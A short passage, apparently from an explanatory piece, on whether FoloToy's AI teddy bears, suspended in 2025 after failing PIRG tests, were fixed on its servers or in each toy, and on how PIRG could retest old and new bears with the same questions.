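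A maker can also repair toys remotely, as Nest did with its smoke alarms. If FoloToy made its changes on its servers, bears bought before the 2025 suspension should have improved along with new ones, but if it changed the software in the bears, some old ones may still be running the version that failed. PIRG could check whether the old bears have improved by asking one from its 2025 tests and a newly bought one the same questions.
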